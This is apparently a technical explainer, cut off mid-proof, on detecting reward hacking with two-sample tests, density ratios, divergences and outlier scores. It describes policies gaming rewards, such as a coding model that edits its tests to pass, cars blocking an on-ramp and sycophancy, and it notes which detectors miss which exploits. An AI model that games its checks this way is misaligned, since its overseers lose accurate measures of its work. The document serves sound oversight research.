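# Using two-sample tests between optimized and demonstrated outcomes to detect reward hacking

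## Reward hacking as a change in the distribution of outcomes

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Reward hacking is a failure in which the system finds behavior that earns a high reward as its designers specified it but does badly on what they wanted. Laidlaw, in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, describes a boat-racing game in which the boat skips the laps and collects points by repeatedly crashing into a wall.

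One proposed way to detect reward hacking is to compare outcomes from behavior that people accept with outcomes from the system after training, using a two-sample test, which is a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. This method is appealing because it does not require measuring what the designers want, which usually nobody can do during training. How well it detects reward hacking depends on how closely a change in outcomes corresponds to a loss in what the designers wanted.

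### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In each state $s$, it assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to every action $a$. For a program that drives a car, the state might be the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the action might be an acceleration. For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the response.

The proxy reward is the number that training increases. It stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers want. Designers may write the proxy by hand or train a second model to produce it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but optimize clicks or watch time because well-being is hard to measure.

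Running a policy many times produces a distribution over states and actions. Its formal name is the occupancy measure, the share of time the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t \, \Pr(\text{policy } \pi \text{ is in } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ at step } t)$$

The policy's return, written $J(\pi, R)$, is the average of the reward $R$ over this distribution:

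$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The true reward $R(s,a)$ for each state-action pair stays fixed while the policy changes, so changing the policy can raise or lower true reward only by changing how often each pair occurs. This is the formal reason to look for reward hacking in the distribution of outcomes.

Demonstrations are records of somebody competent doing the task. For language models, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as prompts paired with expert-written responses. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrations. It is closely related to behavior cloning, an older method that trains a robot or a simulated driver to copy an expert's actions, and neither method uses a reward.

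### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model on a learned proxy reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes its usual three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Developers train a pretrained model on human demonstrations and keep a frozen copy of the result, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (Some use the pretrained model itself as the reference.)
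2. Reward modeling. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give the preferred response the higher score, on the assumption that the probability of preferring one response over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores.
3. Reinforcement learning. Developers train the fine-tuned model to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the probability the new model gives its own responses and the probability the reference model gives them.

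OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example of RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people preferred its answers on instruction-following tasks to those of much larger models without this training. It adds that companies rarely run the pipeline only once, and instead keep collecting preferences and updating the reward model. The KL penalty in RLHF already measures a shift in the distribution of outcomes and is used to limit that shift during training. A shift test would use the same measurement to flag possible reward hacking.

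RLHF is no longer the only kind of RL used on language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, for reasoning and agent work, developers often skip preference tuning and go straight from an instruction-following model to RL on rewards that a program checks, such as whether code passes its tests. These rewards are proxies too. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a program that checks only final answers doesn't assess how the model reached them, so a guess with invented reasoning can get as much reward as a real solution.

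### Why optimization leaves the data

The clearest example is Pan and colleagues' experiment with a traffic simulator in which cars merge from an on-ramp onto a highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and an RL policy controls the rest. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars, which seems nearly equivalent.

Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars. Average commute time also rose, because the cars on the ramp never completed their trips.

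Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained policies in the same kind of simulator. They started with a policy that imitates the human-driver model. Its true reward, which falls as commutes get longer, was −2.28 thousand. Unrestricted optimization for average speed lowered it to −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse.

Average speed was a reasonable proxy for the traffic the designers had in mind, because high speeds and short commutes go together when people drive normally. But human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so normal traffic provides almost no evidence about how well average speed works as a proxy when one does. Optimization selects for a high proxy score, which can result from good behavior or from the proxy overestimating how good the behavior is. Large overestimates are most likely to survive in situations where no data constrained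 the proxy, so a strong optimizer tends to end up in those situations.

The same reasoning applies to a learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\epsilon$. Both the error and the correlation are defined over behavior drawn from the policy that supplied the training data, so the guarantee does not extend to other behavior. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimization moves a language model toward responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial marks of quality.

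### A definition relative to a base policy

A definition of reward hacking has to say which rewards count as proxies and how bad the result must be. If somebody trains a system on the negative of the true reward, the true reward falls, but few people would call that hacking, because the negative was never a sensible proxy. If training on a sensible proxy gives mediocre results, that is probably not hacking either.

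An earlier attempt by Skalse and colleagues, in 2022, asked when a proxy is "unhackable" and found that essentially only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualifies. Laidlaw and colleagues settle both questions by reference to a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which represents the behavior the designers had in mind or the behavior that supplied the data for the reward. A proxy $\tilde R$ is *r*-correlated with the true reward $R$ if, over states and actions drawn from the base policy,

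$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

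$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

If the true reward falls below this threshold, the designers would have done better to keep the base policy. Five test environments fit the definition, including the traffic simulator and a small RLHF experiment. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimizing the proxy pushed the true reward below the base policy's. A lower bound on the change in true reward follows from the same definition.

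*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on it and stress how little it requires of a proxy outside the states the base policy visits, where the proxy can be wrong by any amount and still satisfy the definition.

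Whether a policy counts as reward hacking under this definition depends heavily on the base policy. A policy that games its reward but still beats a poor base policy is not hacking, though it might be if compared with a better one. The choice of base policy can also change the sign of the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed correlates positively with short commutes under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues instead computed the correlation on their own RL agents and found that it was negative for this proxy on the merging road.

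### What to compare with, and at what level

A test for reward hacking needs a reference sample, which is data that plays the role of the base policy. It consists of outcomes that someone is willing to treat as acceptable. The literature contains several candidates.

Human demonstrations come closest to showing what people want, but they are expensive, and human writing differs from a model's in many ways unrelated to reward. Outputs from the model before RL cost less, and a developer can generate them on the same prompts used for the optimized model. In RLHF, the reward model was typically trained on comparisons of the pre-RL model's outputs, so these outputs also show where the proxy reward had training data. However, they are only as good as the fine-tuned model, which RL is meant to improve on.

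A trusted policy is one that people have checked. Pan and colleagues supply their detectors with a policy "verified by humans to have acceptable (but not maximal) reward", in practice a small or medium-sized network that had not discovered the exploit. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare an AI agent with other models on the same tasks, or with itself on other tasks, without requiring anyone to certify the comparison group. This approach assumes that a weaker model, or one with less RL training, has not found the same exploit. If every model in the comparison uses the exploit equally, it will not stand out.

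Detection can also apply to a whole policy, a batch of outputs, or a single outcome. Pan and colleagues ask for each policy to be classified as acceptable or problematic. A team that wants to catch reward hacking during training would test each new batch of outputs, much as developers already track the KL divergence from step to step. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tests whether each response is an outlier relative to the outputs of the fine-tuned model.

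Comparisons at these levels detect different kinds of reward hacking. An exploit that appears in one response out of a thousand barely moves a policy's average, but the response itself may look very odd. Flattery can be visible only in a comparison of whole samples, because each flattering answer might be one the fine-tuned model could easily have written, even though the share of such answers has grown from a few percent to most of them.

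### Shift and harm

Whatever the reference sample and the level, the test measures a shift in outcomes, but the person running it wants to know about true reward. Outcomes can shift without true reward falling, and true reward can fall without a shift that the test detects. The table gives examples of both from the traffic simulator, from an insulin-dosing simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues also used, and from a small language model that plays the word-guessing game Wordle in the blog post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*.

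| | True reward falls below the reference | True reward does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear shift | Cars block the on-ramp: true reward −57.38 thousand, against −2.28 thousand for the base policy | A policy trained directly on the true reward shortens commutes: −0.93 thousand, against −2.28 thousand |
| Little or no shift in what the test measures | Insulin doses stay close to the base policy's, while blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range | A Wordle player retrained with a new random seed and slightly different settings: truth score 0.255, against 0.256 |

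A policy can do harm without a visible shift in outcomes if the test looks at only part of the distribution, or at too few samples. Some shift must still exist, because true reward is an average over the occupancy measure and cannot change unless that measure does. In the insulin example, the proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin, and the policy learns to give slightly less. At any given glucose level, its doses look much like the base policy's. Over time the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose reaches levels that were rare under the base policy. A test on doses misses this shift, which a test on glucose levels would find. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy in language models, where a model can earn extra reward by adopting a flattering tone with very little effect on its overall KL divergence.

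Harmless shifts are the harder case for a shift test because they include every real improvement. Average true reward cannot rise or fall unless behavior changes. The policy trained on the true reward in the traffic simulator had to drive differently from the base policy to shorten commutes, so a sufficiently sensitive test would flag it along with the policy that blocked the ramp. In the Wordle experiments, the author measured the fraction of a trusted player's logged data that still counted after reweighting it to imitate a new player. The fraction was 0.00 for every confirmed hacker tested and 0.03 for the best honest improver, which was also below the author's reliability threshold. Zhong and colleagues therefore leave the verdict to a human reviewer, noting that many of the distinctive patterns their tool finds are legitimate differences in strategy.

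The proxy reward is available during training and helps a little in explaining a shift in outcomes. If the reward falls as the outcomes shift, a failed training run is the more likely explanation. If it rises, the policy may have found an exploit or become better at the task, and the proxy reward cannot distinguish between the two.

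## How the tests, density ratios and outlier scores are computed

Suppose a coding model attempts a set of programming tasks and earns reward when its code passes automatic tests. Its attempts fall into three kinds: plain solutions, clever solutions, and attempts that pass only because the model edited the tests. The table gives made-up shares of each kind for the model before RL, which is the reference, and for two policies that RL might produce.

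| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain solutions | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Clever solutions | 29% | 69% | 19% |
| Edited tests | 1% | 1% | 11% |

If a genuine solution is worth 1 and an edited test is worth 0, the reference and policy A both have a true reward of 0.99, while policy B has a true reward of 0.89, so policy A is benign and policy B is hacking.

A detector gets the code without these labels and has to find the differences itself. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below are what it would find with unlimited data if the policies differed only in the three shares. Policy B's clever solutions, for example, would look just like the reference's.

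### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) turns the comparison into a prediction problem. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes it in five steps.

1. Pool the two samples, labeling each reference outcome 0 and each optimized outcome 1.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part.
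3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can't predict the labels better than chance, so its accuracy on $n$ held-out outcomes is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$. Accuracy is measured only on held-out outcomes because a flexible classifier can memorize the ones it trained on.

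With 400 held-out outcomes, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when accuracy exceeds about 54.1%. An accuracy of 55% is two standard deviations above chance, which gives a p-value of 0.023. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme when the distributions are the same.)

A permutation test replaces the normal approximation with a simulation. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels at random and recomputes the statistic, then counts how often it is at least as high as with the real labels. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) uses this method with a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Each outcome is left out of the training data for about a third of the trees, so those trees can score it fairly and the analyst doesn't need a separate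 test set.

In one example, each sample has 300 points with five coordinates. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both samples, but in one sample the last two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. The test detects the difference with a p-value of 0.0099, or 1/101, the smallest possible with 100 shuffles.

The highest accuracy that any classifier can reach depends on the total variation distance between the distributions. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) defines this as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

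$$\mathrm{TV} = \sup_S \left| P_{\text{opt}}(S) - P_{\text{ref}}(S) \right|$$

Here $P_{\text{opt}}$ is the distribution of the optimized policy's outcomes and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference distribution. For policy A, the set with the largest difference is the clever solutions, with probability 69% under $P_{\text{opt}}$ and 29% under $P_{\text{ref}}$, so the distance is 0.40. For policy B, the set is the edited tests, at 11% and 1%, so the distance is 0.10.

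When the samples are equally large, the best possible accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, which is 70% for policy A and 55% for policy B. A classifier reaches 70% by labeling every clever solution "optimized" and every plain one "reference", and guessing on the edited tests. By this measure, the benign policy A has shifted four times as far as the hacking policy B, because accuracy counts every outcome equally and policy B differs from the reference on few of them.

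A trained classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses its accuracy to get a lower bound on the total variation distance. For any classifier, twice the accuracy minus 1 is at most that distance. An accuracy of 60% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.20, apart from sampling error. The distance could still be large when accuracy is 50%, because the classifier may have missed a real difference.

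The classifier produces a probability for each outcome, and a C2ST normally turns it into a label with a cutoff of one half. *High Probability Lower Bounds* questions whether one half is the best cutoff for detecting a difference, and a higher one works better for policy B. Most of policy B's outcomes are plain solutions, on which the classifier can only guess, and the guesses add noise. Suppose the analyst sets a cutoff high enough that only outcomes with edited tests exceed it. If the 400 held-out outcomes are split equally between policy B and the reference and match the shares in the table, 22 of policy B's outcomes exceed the cutoff, against 2 of the reference's. That difference is more than four standard errors from zero, while the 55% accuracy was only two standard errors above chance. The analyst must choose the cutoff without looking at the held-out labels, or the false-alarm rate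 will be higher than intended.

Unequal sample sizes cause a different problem with the one-half cutoff. Suppose there are three reference outcomes for every outcome from policy A. A clever solution then has only a 44% probability of coming from policy A, so the most accurate classifier labels everything "reference". It is right 75% of the time but detects no difference between the samples. Hediger and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the classes are unequal. They recommend using the optimized sample's share of the training data as the cutoff, here 25%, and averaging the error rates of the two classes, which restores the link to total variation distance.

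A C2ST can also help a reviewer find the cause of an alarm. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the outcomes that the classifier labels with the most confidence. For policy B, those would be the edited tests. An ideal classifier gives them a 92% probability of being optimized.

### Comparing samples with a kernel

The main alternative to a C2ST is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a practical test. They start from the fact that two distributions are the same if every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. Checking every function is impossible with finite data, so they choose a limited class $\mathcal{F}$ and find the largest difference in averages within it:

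$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{opt}}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{ref}}}[f] \right)$$

The analyst specifies the class through a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that measures how similar two outcomes are. No search over functions is then necessary, because the squared MMD has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

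Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent optimized outcomes, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent reference outcomes. The result is large when outcomes resemble others from their own sample more than they resemble outcomes from the other sample. The analyst estimates it by averaging the kernel over all pairs of distinct outcomes, then gets a p-value by shuffling the labels as before.

The simplest kernel is 1 if two outcomes are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two random attempts from the reference match with probability 0.5742, and two from policy A match with probability 0.5662. An attempt from the reference and one from policy A match with probability 0.4102. The squared MMD for policy A is therefore 0.5742 + 0.5662 − 2 × 0.4102 = 0.32. For policy B it is 0.02.

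With this kernel, the squared MMD equals the sum of the squared differences between the shares. Squaring shrinks small differences, so policy B looks even less worrying here than in a C2ST. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel of this type to check whether the model behind a commercial interface still chooses tools the way a reference model does.

Language-model outputs have no natural categories, and two long responses rarely match exactly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) faced this problem in *Model Equality Testing*, when they tested whether companies selling access to Llama models were serving the weights Meta had released. A kernel that counts the positions where two responses have the same token worked best. It detected compressed and watermarked models well with only about ten responses per prompt, and it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints. It was much weaker at detecting a switch to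 16-bit weights.

The kernel determines which differences the two-sample test can find. The token-matching kernel compares how often each token appears at each position, so the test will miss a change that only affects how tokens combine. Gao and colleagues give the example of a kernel that uses only whether a response passes an automatic check, so that the MMD measures a difference in pass rates. If every attempt in the worked example passes its tests, including attempts where the model edited the tests, the MMD with this kernel is exactly zero for both policies.

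Some kernels avoid such blind spots in principle. With a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test can still miss a difference if there is too little data.

Neither classifier tests nor kernel tests are always more sensitive. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared tests on telling Bayesian conference papers from deep-learning ones, a C2ST with a small neural network succeeded in every trial, the standard MMD in 91% and a faster approximation of the MMD in 26%. Hediger and colleagues found that a random forest tends to do well when individual variables differ between the samples, even if only a few do, and that kernel tests may be preferable when the difference is mostly in how variables depend on one another.

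### From a classifier to a density ratio

Accuracy and MMD each describe a whole sample with one number. The density ratio describes each outcome, by how many times more probable it is under the optimized policy than under the reference:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{opt}}(x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

For policy A, the ratio is 0.43 for plain solutions, 2.4 for clever ones and 1 for edited tests. For policy B, it is 1 for plain solutions, 0.66 for clever ones and 11 for edited tests.

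A classifier trained for a C2ST already contains an estimate of this ratio. Let $c(x)$ be the probability it gives that outcome $x$ came from the optimized sample, which has $n_{\text{opt}}$ outcomes against $n_{\text{ref}}$ in the reference sample. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log w(x) = \log \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)} - \log \frac{n_{\text{opt}}}{n_{\text{ref}}}$$

The first term is the classifier's log-odds, and the second corrects for unequal sample sizes. If there are three reference outcomes for every outcome from policy B, an ideal classifier gives an edited test a 79% probability of being optimized. Those odds are 3.67 to 1, and multiplying them by 3 to correct for the sample sizes recovers the ratio of 11.

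Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) build a test directly on this formula in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*. Their statistic is the average estimated log-ratio over the optimized sample, and they compute its p-value by shuffling the labels. They show that if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, no other test would have higher power at the same false-alarm rate. In their first experiment, on normal distributions with different means, every accuracy-based test was less powerful than the version that used the same classifier's probabilities. Accuracy discards information because it counts a correct label the same whether the classifier was 51% or 99% sure.

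*E-valuator* (2025) applies the same formula to AI agents while they work. At each step, it estimates a density ratio between two classes of runs. A simple logistic regression with a few hundred calibration examples was enough to keep false alarms at the intended rate. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier of this kind in RL environments to estimate how far a policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues use the observed frequencies when there are few enough states to count.

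Estimating the ratio is difficult when the distributions are far apart. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifiers typically work well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Above that, the estimates are often severely wrong, and in the paper's experiment an exponential increase in data reduced the error only linearly. When the samples barely overlap, a classifier can separate them perfectly even though the data don't determine how large the ratio should be. Long responses can easily reach this range, since an average shift of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 500 tokens. A classifier may then correctly detect the shift but give a useless estimate of its size.

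Developers of language models can often compute the exact density ratio for a response to a given prompt. If they have access to both models, they can multiply the probabilities that each model gives to the response's tokens, then divide one product by the other.

### KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and effective sample size

Once the density ratio is available, several measures of shift follow from it. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio under the optimized policy, and the chi-squared divergence is the average ratio itself, minus one:

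$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{opt}}}[\log w(x)], \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{opt}}}[w(x)] - 1$$

For policy B, the calculations are

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.70 \log 1 + 0.19 \log 0.655 + 0.11 \log 11 \approx 0.18$$

$$\chi^2 = 0.70 \times 1 + 0.19 \times 0.655 + 0.11 \times 11 - 1 \approx 1.03$$

The same formulas give 0.34 and 0.78 for policy A, so the KL divergence is higher for the benign policy and the chi-squared divergence is higher for the hacking one. This happens because the edited tests' ratio of 11 enters the chi-squared divergence in full but enters the KL divergence only as its logarithm, 2.4. Laidlaw and colleagues note that as the log-ratio grows, an outcome's contribution to the KL divergence rises slowly, while its contribution to the chi-squared divergence rises exponentially.

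The effective sample size (ESS) expresses the same shift as a loss of usable data, and its share of the reference sample is the fraction that the Wordle author reported. Suppose an analyst weights 1,000 reference outcomes by their density ratios to imitate the optimized policy. If a few outcomes carry much of the weight, an average estimated from them is as unreliable as one from a much smaller sample. The ESS is the size of that smaller sample:

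$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \chi^2}$$

$N$ is the number of reference outcomes. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives the approximation. For policy A, the 1,000 outcomes have an effective sample size of about 562, a share of 0.56. For policy B, the effective sample size is about 492, a share of 0.49, because the 10 edited tests in the reference sample are weighted to represent 110.

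*Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives a related inequality, $e^{\mathrm{KL}} \le 1 + \chi^2$, so the ESS share is at most $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the reference sample contains less than one effective outcome for every 22,000 outcomes. In the Wordle study, the ESS share of 0.03 for the best honest player corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 32.

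An ESS from a finite sample can be badly misleading. Suppose the reference sample contains no edited tests. The remaining weights for policy B, 1 and 0.66, are similar, so the formula gives a high ESS share of 0.97. One warning sign is that the average weight, which should be close to 1, is 0.90, because the sample contains none of the edited tests that make up 11% of policy B's outcomes. If the reference policy never edited tests, the density ratio for an edited test would be infinite, as would the KL and chi-squared divergences, but the total variation distance would be only 0.11.

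| Statistic | Policy A (benign) | Policy B (hacking) | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |
| Best classifier accuracy | 70% | 55% | A |
| Squared MMD, same-kind kernel | 0.32 | 0.02 | A |
| KL divergence | 0.34 | 0.18 | A |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.78 | 1.03 | B |
| ESS share (lower means more shift) | 0.56 | 0.49 | B |
| Largest density ratio | 2.4 | 11 | B |

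The direction of the comparison matters too. If the analyst swaps the optimized and reference distributions in the chi-squared formula, the result is 0.77 for policy A and 0.14 for policy B. The edited tests then carry only the 1% weight they have in the reference, and policy A looks worse again.

The KL, chi-squared and total variation measures belong to a family called *f*-divergences, which average a function of the density ratio. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) estimate the ratio once and use it to build a test from any of these divergences. The hockey-stick divergence, another member of the family, adds up only the amounts by which a policy's probability of each outcome exceeds a chosen multiple of the reference's. With a multiple of 3, it is 0 for policy A and 0.08 for policy B.

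Ribero and colleagues found the same dependence on the type of shift in their experiments. When they added smooth ripples to a uniform distribution, MMD had the highest power. When they added a narrow bump to the tail of an exponential distribution, a test based on a smoothed chi-squared divergence did better, and MMD had little power against small bumps. Policy B's edited tests resemble the bump because both are large relative increases in something rare. Ribero and colleagues also combined several divergences into one test, which stayed close to the best individual test on the ripples. A developer who doesn't know what an exploit will look like could use a combined test like this.

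A third sample can help interpret a difference between two others. Ribero and colleagues checked whether an image model had "unlearned" ten training images by comparing it with a model retrained without them. Ordinary MMD tests rejected even properly retrained models every time if the training settings differed. Ribero and colleagues then tested whether a model was closer to the retrained one or to the original, and the properly retrained models passed.

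For reward hacking, the third sample could come from a policy known to hack. If policy B is that policy, the squared MMD between policy A and the reference is 0.32, and between policy A and policy B it is 0.42, so policy A is closer to the reference. This comparison needs an example of hacking in advance, and a policy with a new exploit might be far from both samples.

### Scores for a single outcome

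An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unusual one outcome is relative to the reference, so it can be used to select individual responses for review. Unlike the density ratio, the scores below do not depend on how often the optimized policy produces the outcome.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an outcome lies from the reference average, in units that reflect how much the reference outcomes vary in each direction. The analyst first turns each outcome into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, often taken from a layer of a neural network. If the reference outcomes have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared distance is

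$$D^2(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu)$$

If the numbers follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and the upper tail of that distribution gives a p-value for each outcome. (The chi-squared distribution is different from the chi-squared divergence.) A study covered under the RLHF experiments computes this distance in a reward model's internal representation.

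In the worked example, two numbers represent each outcome, with (1, 0) for plain, (0, 1) for clever and (0, 0) for edited tests. The squared distances are 0.43, 2.4 and 99, respectively. An edited test therefore gets a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-22}$, although one reference outcome in a hundred is an edited test. The p-value is far too small because it assumes a normal distribution, while the outcomes here take only three distinct values. Real features usually depart less from a normal distribution, but the same error can arise. It is safer to rank the outcome's distance among those of held-out reference outcomes, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 here.

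The likelihood score is the probability that the reference model assigns to an outcome. People usually report its negative logarithm, which is higher for more unusual outcomes. In the example, the negative logarithm is 0.36 for plain solutions, 1.24 for clever ones and 4.61 for edited tests. Edited tests are the most unusual outcome on every score, but policies can compare differently depending on which score is averaged over their outcomes. The average squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.8 for policy A and 11.7 for policy B, against 2.0 for the reference. The average negative log-likelihood is 1.01 for policy A and 0.99 for policy B, against 0.65 for the reference, so it barely distinguishes the two policies.

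Likelihood has practical problems with text. A long response has a low probability simply because it contains many tokens, so analysts often divide the log-likelihood by the length. Repetitive nonsense can get a high likelihood because each repetition is easy to predict from the previous ones.

Energy and maximum-logit scores come from a classifier that someone has trained to sort reference outcomes into categories. The classifier gives each category a raw score, or logit, $z_k$, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The maximum-logit score is the largest of them, and the energy combines them all:

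$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

A familiar input usually produces at least one large logit, so a low maximum logit or a high energy suggests that the input is unusual. For example, logits of 6, 1 and 0 give an energy of −6.0, while logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 give a higher energy of −2.1. This pattern is empirical and can fail, because standard training adjusts only the probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes both scores without changing the probabilities.

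A developer can use any of these scores as an alarm by setting a threshold that 1% of reference outcomes exceed. In the example, 1% of policy A's outcomes exceed it, and 11% of policy B's do. The alarm does not detect policy A's large shift because clever solutions are common in the reference, and it would not detect the shift if those solutions were the exploit either.

### What each method needs

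A C2ST, an MMD test with a general-purpose kernel, and a density ratio estimated by a classifier all need only samples from the two distributions, so they work with human demonstrations and with models that a tester can reach only through a commercial interface, as in Gao and colleagues' study. But the tester has to learn the difference between the distributions from data, and a weak classifier or an unsuitable kernel can miss it.

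An exact likelihood score requires outcome probabilities from the reference model, and an exact density ratio requires them from both the reference and optimized models. Human demonstrations don't come with probabilities, so using them as the reference means either training a model to imitate them or working from samples. For a single response to a prompt, the ratio of the models' probabilities captures the whole shift. In a longer task, that ratio can miss a shift like the one in the insulin example, so Laidlaw and colleagues work from samples even though they can compute every action's probability.

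Mahalanobis distance needs a chosen feature space, and energy and maximum-logit scores need a trained classifier. The choice of features or classifier categories can determine whether a score detects an exploit. If the features describe only the algorithm in a solution, many of policy B's edited-test attempts would look ordinary. A feature that records changes to the test files would easily separate them, but someone would have to suspect that kind of cheating before choosing it.

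## What a measured shift implies about true reward

A developer who knows exactly how large the shift is and how much the proxy reward rose still can't tell whether true reward rose or fell. That requires another fact connecting the two rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation $r$ between the two rewards under the base policy to prove a lower bound on true reward.

### A lower bound on the change in true reward

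The bound measures each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations:

$$G = \frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \tilde G = \frac{J(\pi, \tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}$$

$G$ is the gain in true reward and $\tilde G$ is the gain in proxy reward. The theorem is

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

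where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the optimized policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. The theorem applies only if the optimized policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits, because the correlation does not constrain true reward anywhere else.

The proof separates the proxy into a part that tracks true reward and a part that doesn't.

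1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Call the results $Z$ for true reward and $\tilde Z$ for the proxy. $G$ and $\tilde G$ are then the averages of $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ under the optimized policy.
2. Write $\tilde Z = rZ + U$. Because the correlation is $r$, the remainder $U$ is uncorrelated with $Z$ under the base policy, and it has mean 0 and variance $1 - r^2$.
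3. Average both sides under the optimized policy, which gives $\tilde G = rG + \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$, or $G = (\tilde G - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U])/r$. For a given proxy gain, true reward is lower the more the optimized policy favors outcomes with a high $U$.
4. Use the density ratio $w$ to rewrite that average as one under the base policy: $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[wU] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[(w-1)U]$. Subtracting 1 changes nothing because $U$ has mean 0.
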